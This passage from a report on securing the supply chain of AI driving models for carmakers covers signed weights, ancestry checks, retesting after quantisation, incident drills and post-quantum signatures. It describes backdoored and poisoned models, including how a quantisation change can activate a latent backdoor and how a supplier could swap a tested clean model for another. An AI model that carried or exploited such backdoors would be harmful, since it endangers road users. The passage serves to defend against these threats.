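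| Signature | A signature on every file the supplier delivers | The carmaker's build system rejects files without a valid one | A thief steals the key, or an insider signs a bad file |
| Access to weights | The full-precision weights and the compiled version for the car | The carmaker or an independent laboratory tests both | The tests miss an unknown trigger |
| Retesting after every update | A test report that gives the hash of the exact file tested | The carmaker repeats a selection of tests on the car's own chip | A new backdoor passes the same tests |
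| Notice of upstream incidents | A named contact, a deadline and a yearly drill | The carmaker invents an incident and times the response | The upstream developer does not know or does not tell anyone |
| Replacement in cars already sold | A timed rehearsal on real cars | The carmaker's safety and update teams | Some cars stay offline, or the new model shares the fault |

A carmaker can partly verify a model's **ancestry**. Light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to the parent's, so a carmaker with both files can subtract one from the other. If the differences are large and spread throughout the network, the supplier may have named the wrong parent. This check does not work for a distilled model, whose weights can be entirely different from its teacher's. To verify which models served as teachers or labelled the training data, the carmaker needs the supplier's training records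 or an auditor who has seen them.

The carmaker should also let the supplier answer "unknown". If a contract demands a complete answer that nobody has, the supplier will be tempted to guess. If the supplier admits what it doesn't know, the carmaker can see where it needs more testing.

Access to weights is of little use if the tested model is not the one in the car. A dishonest supplier could send a clean model to the laboratory and install another in a sealed unit. It is safest for the carmaker itself to convert the weights it tested to run on the car's chip, then sign the result. If the supplier has to do the conversion, the carmaker can repeat it and compare the files. The files may differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, because some conversion programs time several ways of doing a calculation and choose the fastest. If they differ, the carmaker has to compare the two versions' outputs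 on a large set of images, which could still miss a trigger.

The supplier should retest the model after any change to the weights, the numerical precision, the conversion software or the code that prepares images. Reducing the precision (quantisation), for instance, can activate a backdoor that stays inactive at full precision. A supplier may reasonably object to repeating months of road tests after a minor change, so the contract could require the backdoor scans and a fixed set of driving scenes every time, and longer tests only when the weights change.

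A carmaker needs **notice of incidents** that affect its cars. NVIDIA has a programme for outsiders to report vulnerabilities in Alpamayo 2 Super, but someone also has to tell the carmaker about the relevant reports. The developer of an open-weight model often can't do this, so the tier-2 supplier should watch the developer's announcements and pass them on within a fixed number of days.

The carmaker can run a drill to test whether a supplier's records are good enough. It could pretend that poisoned examples have been found in LingoQA, a public set of driving questions, and ask the supplier which of its models used them. A supplier that had built on Alpamayo 1.5 could answer quickly, because LingoQA is among the 17 datasets listed on that model's card, but it might struggle to say which version of the dataset NVIDIA used. The drill should also include withdrawing a signature, since TAIBOM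 leaves the withdrawal of trust from a compromised component to future work.

If an encoder proves to have a backdoor, the supplier has to find another, fine-tune it, convert it and test the result, which could take months. The carmaker needs a safe fallback in the meantime. Returning to the previous version may not help, because some older models will have the same backdoor. The carmaker could instead keep an older model built on a different encoder ready for use, or switch off the affected function and rely on a separate radar braking system.

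The rehearsal of a model replacement should use cars with different hardware and software versions, including some that have been offline for weeks. It should also measure how many cars still have the old model after a day, a week and a month. The supplier's duty to help has to last as long as the carmaker supports the car, which may be longer than the supplier supports the model or stays in business. If a neutral custodian held a copy of the weights, data records and conversion tools, another company would at least be able to take over.

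### What suppliers are likely to object to

Suppliers will probably object most strongly to disclosing trade secrets. The weights are the product, and a list of datasets may reveal how a company achieved its results. One compromise, already known to the engineers in the Swedish interview study, is to show development work only during on-site joint reviews. A carmaker could run its own scanners at the supplier's premises and take away only the results.

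An independent laboratory could do the same for several customers under a confidentiality agreement. It should report what it tested, including the kinds of trigger, as well as whether the model passed. Ideally, the carmaker would choose the laboratory, since one that depends on the supplier for work has a reason to be lenient.

The supplier could give the carmaker hashes of its training data without naming the data. If someone later publishes the hashes of poisoned clips, the carmaker can look for matches. But cropping or compressing a clip changes its hash, so the supplier would need to record the hashes of the original files. Hashes also don't fully hide the use of public data, because anyone can download a public dataset and compute the same hashes.

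Cost is a weaker objection to the records than to the audits and rehearsals. AIBoMGen's timings suggest that producing a record takes little computing, but someone still has to set up the system and investigate errors, and smaller suppliers may not have the staff. A carmaker can reduce the burden by requiring the full specification only for models that can steer or brake, and by accepting an audit that another carmaker has already paid for. If it also insists on the lowest price, the supplier will probably provide less thorough paperwork.

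The hardest objection is that the supplier does not know what is in its upstream data. A tier-2 supplier that fine-tunes Cosmos-Reason2 cannot make Alibaba disclose every web page used to train the underlying model, Qwen3-VL. NVIDIA also promises little under the standard licence on its model card, which provides the model "AS IS" and requires the user to compensate NVIDIA for third-party claims arising from its use. NVIDIA offers custom licences, so a large carmaker might negotiate better terms.

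An audit can confirm what the supplier did with the encoder, but it cannot recover records that the upstream developer never shared. The carmaker then has to either accept the encoder without those records, adding stricter tests and an independent emergency brake, or ask the supplier to use a different pre-trained model. KE:SAI's openly documented driving model suggests that more traceable alternatives are possible, at least in simulation.

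Carmakers could also support a shared training service. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back a platform like theirs. For cars, a testing organisation might run the final fine-tuning and attest to how it was done, while keeping the supplier's data confidential. This would cover only the last stage of training, so a backdoor in the parent model could survive.

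### Signatures have to outlast the car

A car sold in 2027 may still be on the road in the 2040s. If someone learns to forge the model supplier's digital signatures during that time, they could make a backdoored update look genuine. They could also fake a record of which model the supplier delivered years earlier, which would make a crash harder to investigate.

Many digital signatures in use today depend on RSA or elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key and use it to forge signatures. No such computer is known to exist, but one could be built well within a car's lifetime. Post-quantum signatures are designed to resist this attack.

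New contracts should therefore require post-quantum signatures. The US standards agency NIST has approved two suitable types, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA relies on module lattices, but Anthropic's November attack on these does not break it. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. A cautious carmaker could require both signatures on each model and have the car reject the file unless both are valid. An attacker would then have to break both schemes, which rely on different mathematics. The signatures would add tens of kilobytes at most, which is trivial for a model of several gigabytes.

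The car's hardware may be a bigger obstacle, because some control units have the signature-checking method or the public key built into a chip, where no software update can change it. The carmaker should ask the tier-1 supplier to show, on the production unit, that it can install a new key and switch to a new algorithm. For units that can't do this, the carmaker needs another way to block forged updates, such as checking them first on a newer computer elsewhere in the car.

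The carmaker or an independent archive can keep old records verifiable by signing their existing hashes and signatures again with a newer method, and adding a trusted date, before the old algorithm becomes unsafe. An investigator in 2040 could then show that the record existed before forgery became possible. A new signature added after the old ones are already easy to forge cannot restore that proof.
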